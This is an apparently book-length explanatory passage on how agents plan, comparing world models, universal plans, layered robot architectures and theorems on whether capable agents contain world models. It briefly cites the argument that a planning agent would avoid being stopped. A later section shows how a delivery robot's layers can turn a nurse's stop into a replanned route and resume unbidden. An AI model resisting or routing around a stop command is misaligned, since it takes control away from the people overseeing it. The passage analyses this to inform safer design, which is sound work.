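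It also helps if the planner scores the last state of each plan by its value *V*\*, or by a good estimate of it, because that value accounts for the rest of the journey. A place outside the alcove then scores higher than one at the partition, even though it is further from the lamp. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, describes TD-MPC2, a system of this kind that combines a limited horizon with learned value estimates.

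### Learned world models

In the examples so far, an engineer wrote the world model. An agent can also learn one from experience, in the simplest case by counting. If the short corridor was blocked on 60 of the robot's 200 recorded trips, the model gives a blockage a probability of 0.3. For a machine whose next state is a fixed linear function of its present state and input, Zhu describes fitting the coefficients by least squares, so that the predicted next states are as close as possible to the recorded ones. Neural networks do the same for relations that are too complicated to write down.

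A learned model can contain errors that experience does not correct. Suppose a week of unusually frequent blockages raises the estimated chance of a blockage to 0.5. The robot then calculates that the short corridor takes 8 minutes on average, so it always takes the long one. Unless it has the sensor, it collects no new data about the short corridor, and the estimate stays at 0.5. An estimate that is too low does less lasting harm, because the robot keeps using the corridor and soon encounters the blockages. Designers often make learning agents occasionally try actions that seem worse, so that the agents can correct estimates they would otherwise never test.

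MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, showed that a learned model can be very different from a map. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the model as three learned functions. The first turns recent observations, such as the position on a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third estimates which moves are promising from any hidden state and how well the game will go from there.

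Before each move, MuZero searches a tree of possible continuations. It follows the branch that looks most promising, adds a new position at the end and estimates that position's value. It then passes the estimate back up the branch, which affects where it searches next. It did this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari video games, and then favoured the move the search had visited most. Although MuZero did not have the rules of Go, chess or shogi, it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that did.

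MuZero's training rewarded only accurate predictions of reward, value and good moves. Its hidden states did not have to correspond to real board positions, so an engineer who reads one out gets numbers with no assigned meaning. MuZero also played Atari games well when it chose moves from its trained policy alone, without searching ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search, which raises the question of whether such a policy contains its own model.

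Dreamer, another family of learning agents, uses its world model mainly for practice. It learns to predict how its surroundings respond to actions, then trains a policy on many episodes simulated from those predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that a version of Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which collected diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned from existing recordings and needed a hundredth of the data that an earlier OpenAI agent used.

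When a trained Dreamer agent acts, its model summarises what it has observed so far, and its policy turns this summary into an action. The agent doesn't compare the predicted results of different actions, so in that respect it resembles the textbook "model-based reflex agent".

Other current systems do plan as they act. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) presents a robot system that represents a scene as a cloud of particles and predicts how they will move. The system tries random sequences of actions in the model, keeps the best ones, generates similar sequences and repeats the process. It then carries out the beginning of the best sequence and plans again from the latest observation. *LaLa-World* (2026) uses the same search, but describes the candidate actions to its model in ordinary language. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. A model can also be used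 to check actions that another system proposes. When Alrasheed and colleagues used one to choose among eight actions proposed by a trained robot policy, success rose from 65% to 77%.

### What "world model" means

Researchers now use the term "world model" for several different things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them. But the team finds no agreement today on what a world model is or what it should predict. It cites the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who classifies world models into renderers, which generate images; simulators, which predict how states change; and planners, which propose actions.

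Much of the disagreement over the term "world model" is about video. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), NVIDIA defines world models as systems that learn how an environment behaves and generate videos of it, while the researchers behind Dreamer treat predicting the effects of actions as the core feature. The survey *World Models* (2026) proposes the name "predictive world models" for systems that forecast the results of actions and "generative world simulators" for systems that produce realistic images or sound but may not support control.

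Here, "world model" has its narrower meaning of a model whose predictions depend on the agent's action. A video generator trained on hospital footage might produce a convincing scene of a bed coming round the corner, but if it doesn't take the robot's action as an input, it can't help the robot decide between turning left and waiting. As Zhu points out, a model without that input averages over whatever the people or machines in its training data did. The delivery robot's three travel times and one probability do count as a world model, although they don't describe what the corridor looks like.

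### Planning, deliberating and maximising

An agent can plan, deliberate or maximise without doing the other two, though people often treat all three as the same thing. A classical symbolic planner has a model made of rules such as "if the robot is at the lift and presses the button, the door opens". It searches for a sequence of actions that ends with the medicine on the ward. This kind of goal is either met or not, so the planner has no utility for weighing a likely short delay against a small risk of a long one.

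A belief-desire-intention agent keeps a record of what it takes to be true, its aims, and its intentions, which are the aims it has committed to. In the usual version, it picks a ready-made plan from a library and sticks to it until the plan succeeds, fails or no longer makes sense. The agent deliberates, but it need not compare expected utilities.

A model-free delivery robot tries both corridors many times and keeps a running average of the reward for each. The averages settle near −6.4 for the short corridor and −7 for the other, so the robot takes the short corridor, just as the planning robot does. It has learned which corridor gives the higher average reward without storing anything about blockages or predicting what it will find round the corner.

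| Agent | Predicts results of actions when it acts? | Has a utility or reward? | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner | Yes | No, only a goal | Finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal |
| Belief-desire-intention agent | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Commits to an aim and follows a plan for it |
| Model-free learner | No | Yes, reward during learning | Takes the action with the best record |
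| Dreamer, once trained | No | Yes, reward during learning | Runs a policy that it learned in simulation |
| Decision-theoretic agent | Yes | Yes | Takes the action with the highest expected utility |

Only the decision-theoretic agent in the last row uses both a model and a utility while it acts, and the standard argument that an agent would avoid being stopped requires both. The same program can belong in different rows depending on how it is run. MuZero belongs in the last row when it searches 800 continuations before a move. If its operator turns the search off to save time, it chooses moves from its trained policy alone, much as Dreamer does, although the model is still in its memory.

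## Speed, memory and performance, and how the two designs are combined

MuZero chooses moves faster with its search turned off because it relies on the heavy computation already done during training. Every designer of an agent has to decide how much to compute in advance and how much to leave until the agent acts. Computing in advance allows quick reactions, but it uses memory and covers only the situations that a designer or a training process prepared for. Computing on the spot can handle new situations, but it takes time, and the world may change before the agent has finished. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller that learned to produce the action sequences a planner would otherwise find by searching through a learned world model. The controller succeeded at least as often as the search did and made each decision 3 to 49 times as fast.

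### A stored action for every state

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) describes the extreme case of computing actions in advance. A universal plan is a policy that stores an action for every possible state, and a program can generate it from the goal and a description of what each action does. If the delivery robot has a universal plan for reaching the ward and a porter pushes it into a side room, it looks up the action for the side room and carries on without replanning.

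Two years later Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that such plans are usually too large to store. Suppose a robot has *n* sensors and *a* outputs, each either on or off. If the sensor readings can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ situations, and each needs one of 2ᵃ combinations of outputs. This gives the number of possible universal plans:

2^(*a* × 2ⁿ)

Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could store such a plan. In a circuit of *g* gates, each gate is one of 16 types and has two inputs. Every gate input and every output of the circuit connects to one of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. So the number of circuits is at most:

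16ᵍ × (*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ

If there are more plans than circuits of a given size, some plans do not fit into a circuit of that size. A robot that decides only whether to brake has *a* = 1. With two sensors, it can face 4 situations and has 2⁴ = 16 possible plans. With ten sensors, it can face 1,024 situations and has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible plans, and circuits must have 63 gates before there are as many circuits as plans. That threshold rises to about 31,000 gates with twenty sensors and about 20 million with thirty. Each additional sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit for a typical plan, even though the robot still makes only one yes-or-no decision.

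Ginsberg also doubted that real tasks are simpler than the typical case. He imagined someone trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a few attempts, the person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best response depends on where the baby is and whose baby it is, and a universal plan would have to account for all of this in advance. He accepted stored reactions for activities such as walking or playing a video game, and he thought it practical to prepare for every reasonably likely event, but he objected to preparing for every possible one.

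### Blockhead and the cache

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies to any calculation with many inputs. It would therefore also show that vision is impossible, since an image has a huge number of possible combinations of pixels. Vision is possible because real images have structure, which makes most of those combinations irrelevant, and Chapman thought the same was true of action. A system can also save a great deal of circuitry by storing a little state, but Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan does not allow this.

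Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman's demonstration program, Blockhead, copied any stack of lettered blocks in a world of 45 blocks with about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. It made its decisions with a circuit of 152 gates, which controlled a simulated visual system with a handful of markers, or pointers to places in the image.

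To copy a stack, Blockhead put a marker on any block, moved it down to the table and then jumped it to the right until it reached the bottom block of the rightmost stack. If that block was an "e", Blockhead put a second marker on another "e" and a third on top of whatever was piled on it. Blockhead moved the pile to the table one block at a time and put the "e" in place. Then it moved the first marker up one block and repeated the procedure, stopping when the marker reached empty space. The other letters never mattered, so the circuit needed no rules about them.

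Blockhead shows that a task can have a huge number of states without needing a huge controller. It is weaker evidence that seeing can replace planning, because its visual system read the blocks' positions and labels directly from the simulation, and the operation "find a block with this label" solved much of the problem. Ginsberg had objected to an earlier program whose sensors reported which block to move first. The task also has no dead ends like the delivery robot's alcove, since any block can go on the table.

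Schoppers defended universal plans on different grounds. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) describes them as a cache, a store of ready answers that uses memory to save time on average. Suppose the delivery robot takes two seconds to plan a response and a thousandth of a second to look one up. If its cache covers 95% of the situations it meets, the average response takes about a tenth of a second. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from caches, which hold the results of earlier planning for some of them. Ginsberg had already called a cache of likely situations practical, so the two sides were closer than their titles suggest. They still differed over what happens in situations the cache doesn't cover, when someone or something has to work out a new response.

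Schoppers's *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) argues that Ginsberg's calculation of the size of universal plans is unusable because it assumes that sensor readings are independent. A world of *N* blocks has roughly *N* to the power *N* states, but the paper estimates that universal plans grow only in proportion to *N*³. Going from 9 blocks to 18 multiplies the number of states by about a hundred trillion but the size of the plan by only about eight. The plans stay this small because their rules use variables, so a single rule such as "if anything is on top of block X, move it to the table" covers every block.

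### What small, fast plans cannot do

The blocks world is an especially regular problem. *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, by Jonsson and Bäckström, proves a more general result. Its requirements for a universal plan are weak. The plan must choose only possible actions, signal success exactly when the agent has reached the goal, and reach the goal in a finite number of steps whenever it is reachable, however indirect the route. The paper calls this last condition acceptance-completeness. For some families of planning problems, no universal plan of polynomial size and running time can meet it unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

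A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. If n is the size, 2ⁿ is not polynomial, because it eventually outgrows every such power. The polynomial hierarchy arranges classes of problems in levels. Near the bottom are P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP, those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If the hierarchy collapsed, all the classes above a certain level would be the same. Most complexity theorists expect that it does not collapse. If they are right, then for some kinds of task, any agent that always decides in polynomial time and has a memory of polynomial size will sometimes fail to reach a goal it could have reached.

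The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. A puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution makes each of its *n* variables true or false so that every condition holds. In the planning version, the agent sets each variable once and ticks off the conditions that its choices satisfy, which takes at most 8*n*³ + 2*n* steps. A small, fast universal plan would always make the right choices, so a single plan would quickly solve every solvable puzzle with *n* variables, and getting stuck would show that a puzzle has no solution. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that having a small, fast method for each puzzle size would make the hierarchy collapse.

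The difficulty disappears if the designer drops the limit on either memory or time. With enough memory, the agent can store an exponentially large table as a decision tree and still find each action quickly. With enough time, a small planner can recompute the shortest plan at every step and carry out its first action. The plan has to be the shortest because the agent could otherwise go back and forth forever. For example, a delivery robot at junction A might find a valid plan that begins by driving to junction B, and at B it might find another valid plan that begins by driving back to A.

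The theorem gives planners no advantage, because it covers any mechanism of polynomial size and running time, including a neural network or a planner that has to answer before a deadline. It also concerns whole families of problems, many of which may never come up in a hospital. As Jonsson and Bäckström point out, a small, fast universal plan does exist for any problem whose shortest solution a computer can find in polynomial time. Finding a route on a floor plan is one such problem. For a single destination in a building with 1,000 junctions, a table listing one turn per junction is enough. Fitting twenty deliveries with separate deadlines into one round is much harder, because a choice that looks fine at the first ward can make the nineteenth delivery late.

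### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that computes on the spot also has to decide how often to reconsider. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every step. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared the two in 1991 in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. In the original game, an agent scores by pushing tiles into holes. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, describe the simpler version that Kinny and Georgeff used, in which an agent scores by reaching a hole. The agent always knew where the holes were and planned a path to one hole at a time. The experimenters could vary how many steps the world took for each step of the agent, and how many steps' worth of time the agent spent making a plan.

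Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering their plans. When the world changed fast and planning took little time, cautious agents did better, because they stopped chasing holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones nearby.

The delivery robot example shows why both factors matter. Suppose a trip takes ten one-minute moves, and the ward cancels some orders after the fifth move. The bold robot plans once and finds out about a cancellation only when it arrives. The cautious robot plans before every move, so it gives up on a cancelled trip at its sixth round of planning.

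| Time to make a plan | Bold, every trip | Cautious, order stands | Cautious, order cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 11 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 20 minutes | 11 minutes |

When planning takes six seconds, the cautious robot is faster on average than the bold one if the ward cancels more than one order in six. It is never faster on average when planning takes a minute, because it then takes as long as the bold one even on cancelled trips.

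Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and earned more points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 speeds of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, each lasting 80,000 clock ticks. On average, the most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every speed. Its lead was largest at middling speeds and not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings. Pollack explains that agents in a slow world have enough time to reconsider anyway, while agents in a very fast one miss so many chances that passing up a good new option does more harm.

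Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no speed at which the least committed agent was ahead. The difference probably comes from how long reconsidering took in each version of the game, as in the two rows of the table. Pollack's committed agents ignored options that conflicted with their current plan unless an option looked important enough to trigger an override.

Tileworld also shows how quickly a table with an entry for every state becomes unmanageable. Simari and Parsons wanted to compare agents that commit to a plan with the best possible policy, but that policy had to be computed for every position of the agent and every pattern of holes. A 4×4 grid has about a million such states, a 5×5 grid has 838,860,800, and a 7×7 grid has about 10¹⁶. They therefore used simplified policies. One considered only the nearest hole, which cuts the 7×7 grid to 2,401 states. Another combined the solutions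 of four 4×4 grids around the agent. The simplified policies did better than the agents that committed to a plan on the 7×7 grid, but those agents did better on a 20×20 grid, without ever calculating an expected utility.

### Three layers

Most robot builders responded to this trade-off by using both designs in one machine. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* recounts that at least three research groups independently built the same kind of hybrid within a few years of Chapman's 1989 warning against combining the two. Chapman had argued that planning took so much computation, and reactive systems looked ahead so little, that even the combination would be useless.

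Gat's group had run into the limits of reactive robots. Tooth, a robot with two small processors, collected styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb. It worked reliably in dozens of trials, but somebody had to rewrite its program to give it any other task. Robots that planned first and then followed the plan blindly had a different problem, which Gat calls "running researcher syndrome". When the robot took a wrong turn, the researcher had to chase it to press its emergency stop.

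The three layers differ in what they store:

- The controller links sensors directly to motors. It stores almost nothing, and whatever it does store soon expires. It also has to detect when it has failed.
- The sequencer remembers what has happened so far. It chooses which of the controller's behaviours to run next and reacts when one fails, but it does not search through possible futures.
- The deliberator, or planner, predicts. It may take so long that the robot changes its behaviour several times before an answer arrives.

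In the delivery robot, the controller would brake for people and follow walls. The sequencer would work through the trip: drive to the lift, wait for the doors, ride up, drive to the ward, unlock the lid. The planner would choose the route. If a bed blocks the corridor, the controller stops the robot at once, the sequencer waits half a minute in case somebody moves the bed, and the planner then looks for another route.

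Gat's example is Alfred, a robot that took part in a 1993 competition. In one event, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it, starting from an unknown position. The controller constantly ran a safety routine that slowed the robot near obstacles and stopped it before a collision. The sequencer made it follow a wall and recorded its turns. The planner compared that record with a map until only one position fitted, then planned a path. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although a person had to tell it when the coffeepot was near because it had no sensor for coffeepots. One programmer wrote all the contest code in three days.

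Gat takes this as evidence that a good division into layers lets simple algorithms perform complicated tasks. The result counts against Chapman's prediction, but a single contest with a small, accurately mapped maze can't establish Gat's claim in general. Alfred's planner was practical because the sequencer called it only occasionally and the maze was small enough to search completely.

### Slow reasoning and fast action in current robots

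Many robots of 2025 and 2026 have a similar division, with neural networks in place of most of the handwritten code. The fast part is often a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The slow part is usually a larger model that reasons about the task. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a pair in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans a task, such as sorting waste, and sends each step as an instruction in ordinary language to Gemini Robotics 1.5, which carries it out. The company has since released successors to both. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a newer reasoning model, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents a newer action model.

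The navigation system in *ABot-N1* (2026) is closest to a delivery robot. Its slow part, a model with 4 billion parameters, reasons about where to go and marks a target point in the camera image. Its fast part, with 2 billion, steers towards that point and keeps tracking it until a new one arrives.

*ZimaBlue* (2026) tested on a real robot how much a fast branch adds to a slow model. The slow model alone produced 24 steps of movement at a time. In the combined system, a fast branch used the latest camera image and the slow branch's predictions to correct the movements. The combination helped most in tasks where the robot had to keep checking what it saw and recover when the scene changed. A compressed version, built to run faster, had an average success rate of 75.0% across the tasks, compared with 77.8% for the full version.

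Planning with a learned world model is also getting faster. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner of this kind that succeeded in 96.5% of attempts on four simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position, and planned 2.41 times as fast as a rival method. With deadlines for carrying out the task, it succeeded in 87.67% of attempts, and in 73.83% when conditions changed in ways its training had not covered. These results weaken the old assumption that a planner is too slow to control movement directly. Gat himself accepted that the controller could contain a planner if planning became fast enough relative to the changes around the robot. But the tests were simulations, and a real setting such as a hospital corridor at visiting time contains many more moving things.

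### Commands and conflicts between layers

Commands can enter a layered robot at several places. A new destination belongs in the planner, an instruction to skip one ward belongs in the sequencer, and a speed limit belongs in the controller. This solves Tooth's problem, since staff can change the task without touching the code that avoids collisions. It also means a command takes effect only as fast as the layer that receives it runs, and only if the layers below carry it out.

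Suppose a delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second and its slow part issues new guidance every two seconds. If a nurse cancels the destination through the slow part, the robot may travel another four metres towards it. If the slow part crashes, the fast part may go on following its last guidance indefinitely. In Brooks's robots, a higher layer's message lapsed after two clock ticks unless the layer renewed it. Some current designs have no such limit. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes an earlier system whose fast part uses the slow part's latest output regardless of its age. Leap-VLA's own fast part receives the measured age of the guidance as an input, so it can learn to allow for delays. For a cancelled order, a fixed expiry time would be safer, because it does not depend on what the network has learned.

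How the slow part is connected to the fast one also matters. In many systems, the slow part influences the fast one only through an instruction or a list of numbers. *RoboDuo* (2026) points out that such a signal can change what a policy attends to, but cannot end a movement, retry a step or hand control to another policy. In RoboDuo, the slow part therefore writes a program. The program switches between two action policies, one for the whole task and one for single steps such as grasping a bowl, and checks whether each step has worked. On a robot without such a program, the instruction "stop" is just another input to a network, and the robot may keep moving.

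Layers can also conflict. A planner may send the robot down a corridor while the controller stops it because somebody is standing there. Brooks's subsumption design gave priority to the higher layer, but Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, whom Gat quotes, tried it and concluded that the lower layer should sometimes override the higher one. They are clearly right about collisions, because the controller has the most recent sensor readings. But no fixed order suits every conflict. If a nurse tells the robot to wait outside a room and the controller moves it aside for a passing bed, the robot should let the bed through and then return to the door. In *Fast and Accurate* (2026), a learned switch decides whether a slow deliberative model or a fast reactive one is in charge at any moment. Staff who send a command to one model then need to know whether it still applies after the switch selects the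 other.

The most awkward conflict comes from the robot's ability to recover from failures. In a three-layer design, the controller reports when it cannot carry out a behaviour, and the sequencer tries something else. Suppose a nurse stops the delivery robot through a command to the controller alone. The sequencer detects only that the robot isn't moving, so it treats the corridor as blocked and requests another route from the planner. When the nurse releases the stop, the robot drives off along the new route, although every layer has worked as intended and nobody has told the robot to resume. To prevent this, designers have to send the stop to every layer as a command distinct from a blockage, and make the sequencer wait for a person's instruction before the robot moves again.

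## Whether a capable agent can do without a model of the world

An engineer can tell which layers of a hybrid robot do the planning, because somebody wrote each layer for a purpose. A trained neural network is harder to classify. Even if its designers gave it no world model or search procedure, it may have acquired something like both during training, so its design alone doesn't show whether it is reactive.

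The choices of such a network might contain enough information for somebody to reconstruct how the world responds to its actions, and the network might also use that information to look ahead as it acts. Mathematicians have proved results about whether the information is present, but evidence about whether a network uses it has to come from experiments on the inside of networks.

### The good regulator theorem

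The best-known early argument that capable agents need models comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that successful control requires making a model. In their setting, a regulator responds to a system's varying state, and the outcome depends on both the state and the response. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure predictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes more varied.

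To prove this, suppose that in one state of the system the regulator tosses a coin between two responses with different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common, so it was not the best possible regulator. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states and a coin toss in one of them. One outcome occurs 5/6 of the time and the other 1/6, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response with the more common outcome, the outcome is always the same and the entropy is zero. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the coin toss doesn't make the outcome less predictable, but Conant and Ashby call it unnecessarily complex. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each state.

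The theorem establishes only that, and Conant and Ashby call this fixed set of responses a model. Suppose the delivery robot carries a cool box, and the outcome is whether the medicine stays below 8°C. A cooler that always runs at full power keeps the medicine cold in every corridor. By the theorem's standard it is a perfect regulator and a model of the corridors, but nobody could learn anything about the corridors from it, because it responds to all of them in the same way. The outcome need not even be useful, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F also produces an outcome with very low entropy.

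The theorem also has demanding premises, such as the requirement that the regulator observe the exact state of the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repaired the result by changing what counts as a model. It proves that whenever an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the surroundings, which the agent updates consistently as sensor readings arrive. This theorem covers far more agents, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's interpretation. For example, the cooler's only belief would be that the corridor is in a state where full power is enough.

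### Extracting a model with either-or goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently general agent's choices can be used to estimate, with limited error, the transition probabilities that make up a world model. They require such an estimate as evidence that an agent has a model, and do not accept fixed responses as meaningful evidence of one.

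The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another does not change over time, and the agent has at least two actions. The agent takes a goal as input and always makes the same choice when the goal and the history are the same. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the lift, then the ward", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

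The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. With δ = 0.2, an agent needs at least a 72% chance of success at a goal that an ideal agent would achieve 90% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's inner workings or training.

The delivery robot's short corridor, which has an obstacle in it on 30% of trips, can illustrate the method. Suppose an inspector does not know this figure and cannot look inside the robot. The inspector sets it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

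- show a green light, then make ten trips and find the corridor blocked on at most *r* of them
- show a red light, then make ten trips and find it blocked on more than *r* of them

The robot cannot influence the blockages, so its only decision is which light to show, and a competent robot bets on the more likely result. When *r* is 2, the chance of "at most *r*" is 38%, so the robot shows red. When *r* is 3, the chance is 65%, so it shows green. The switch at 3 out of 10 indicates a blockage rate of about 0.3.

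The switching point is less certain when the robot is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot may show green when *r* is 2, because green gives it a 38% chance, just over six-tenths of the 62% chance red would give it. It still has to show red when *r* is 1 and green when *r* is 3, so the estimate is either 0.2 or 0.3.

By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the inspector obtains a complete world model. If *P* is a true probability and *P̂* the estimate, the error is at most:

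|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0, this limit is about 0.22 at depth 11 (√(0.5/10)) and about 0.07 at depth 101 (√(0.5/100)). An agent that manages only short sequences therefore need not have an accurate model of the world, since an error of 0.22 could turn a probability of 0.5 into an estimate of 0.28 or 0.72. Greater depth can compensate for frequent failure, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reaches the same limit of 0.07 at depth 1,001.

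The bound is weak for rare events. If a fire door jams once in a thousand trips, the permitted error in the estimated probability of a jam at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. A robot could therefore meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about how often the door jams.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities, many of them zero. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply to them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the goal depth, so quadrupling the depth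 roughly halved the error. This is good evidence that the result holds when an agent is competent only on average, though it gives little indication of how many questions an inspector would need to ask in a setting as complex as a hospital.

### Short horizons, uneven skills and hidden states

A companion theorem covers myopic agents, which have to reach their goal with their next action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices do not narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability, which remains 0 to 1. The agent only needs to know which action has the best chance of reaching the goal. If turning left gets the robot to a door 90% of the time and turning right 20% of the time, it turns left, and it would do the same if the figures were 30% and 20%. So a myopic agent does not need a world model, although the theorem does not rule out that it has one.

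Real agents are also better at some tasks than at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose actions using only the current state and goal. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Richens and colleagues' condition can therefore hold for such an agent only up to a limited goal depth.

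Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. A robot might therefore pass for its usual routes and fail for the kitchen. For an agent that never falls short on these goals, the error is at most 1/(2(*n* + 1)), or about 0.005 at depth 101. With a failure rate of 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, the limit is about 0.037, and greater depth would reduce it only slightly. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so staff can use it to check whether a robot knows a corridor they have already measured, but not to learn about an unmeasured one.

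*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two other assumptions, that the agent chooses deterministically and that it sees the full state. The failure rate must now be below 0.5, because an agent that always chose between the two options by coin toss could reach half the best possible success rate without revealing anything. The guarantee is also weaker. For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0, the limit at depth 101 rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

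Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that does not randomise. Suppose the delivery robot can aim either for a blockage on its next trip or for a run of clear trips. The chance of a blockage is 0.3, of three clear trips in a row 0.34, and of four 0.24. A perfect robot chooses the clear run when it is three trips long and the blockage when it is four. An inspector can work out from these two choices alone that the blockage rate is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

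Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Its goals concern the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. The goals also have no time limit, so the agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random until it succeeds. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false for agents that also have to be quick, such as a robot delivering insulin.

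Both versions also assume that someone gives the agent an explicit goal, which the inspector can vary. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that receives no explicit goal and has to infer its situation from its own experience. Whatever it knows about the world must then be in its memory. A delivery robot that has just moved to another hospital is in a similar position.

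### Having the information and using it

Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose the robot only looks up its moves in a precomputed table that covers every goal and history. The questions about red and green lights would still reveal the blockage rate, even though the robot predicts nothing when it acts.

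The theorem therefore undermines only part of Brooks's case for using the world as its own model. A general agent must acquire information about how the world works, but it might still act without consulting that information as a model. A table covering every possible goal would be far too large to store, so a network that handles many goals must choose its actions in some more compact way. Looking ahead is one such way, but we cannot tell from the proof whether a particular network does it.

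### A model-free agent that learned to plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One push can leave a box stuck and make the level unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The network uses a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, and runs three rounds of computation before every move. It trained on 250 million moves and has no built-in component for predicting the next state.

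Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. A probe given only the 32 numbers one layer stored for that square did far better than a probe given the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

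As the network computed, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, an unworkable short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as they should if the agent had been improving its plan. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is the weakest part of the study because it comes mostly from individual examples.

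The strongest evidence comes from changing the agent's plans. The researchers built levels in which the agent, or one of the boxes, could take a short route or a long one. The agent normally chose the short route. They then altered its memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

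| Route and pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
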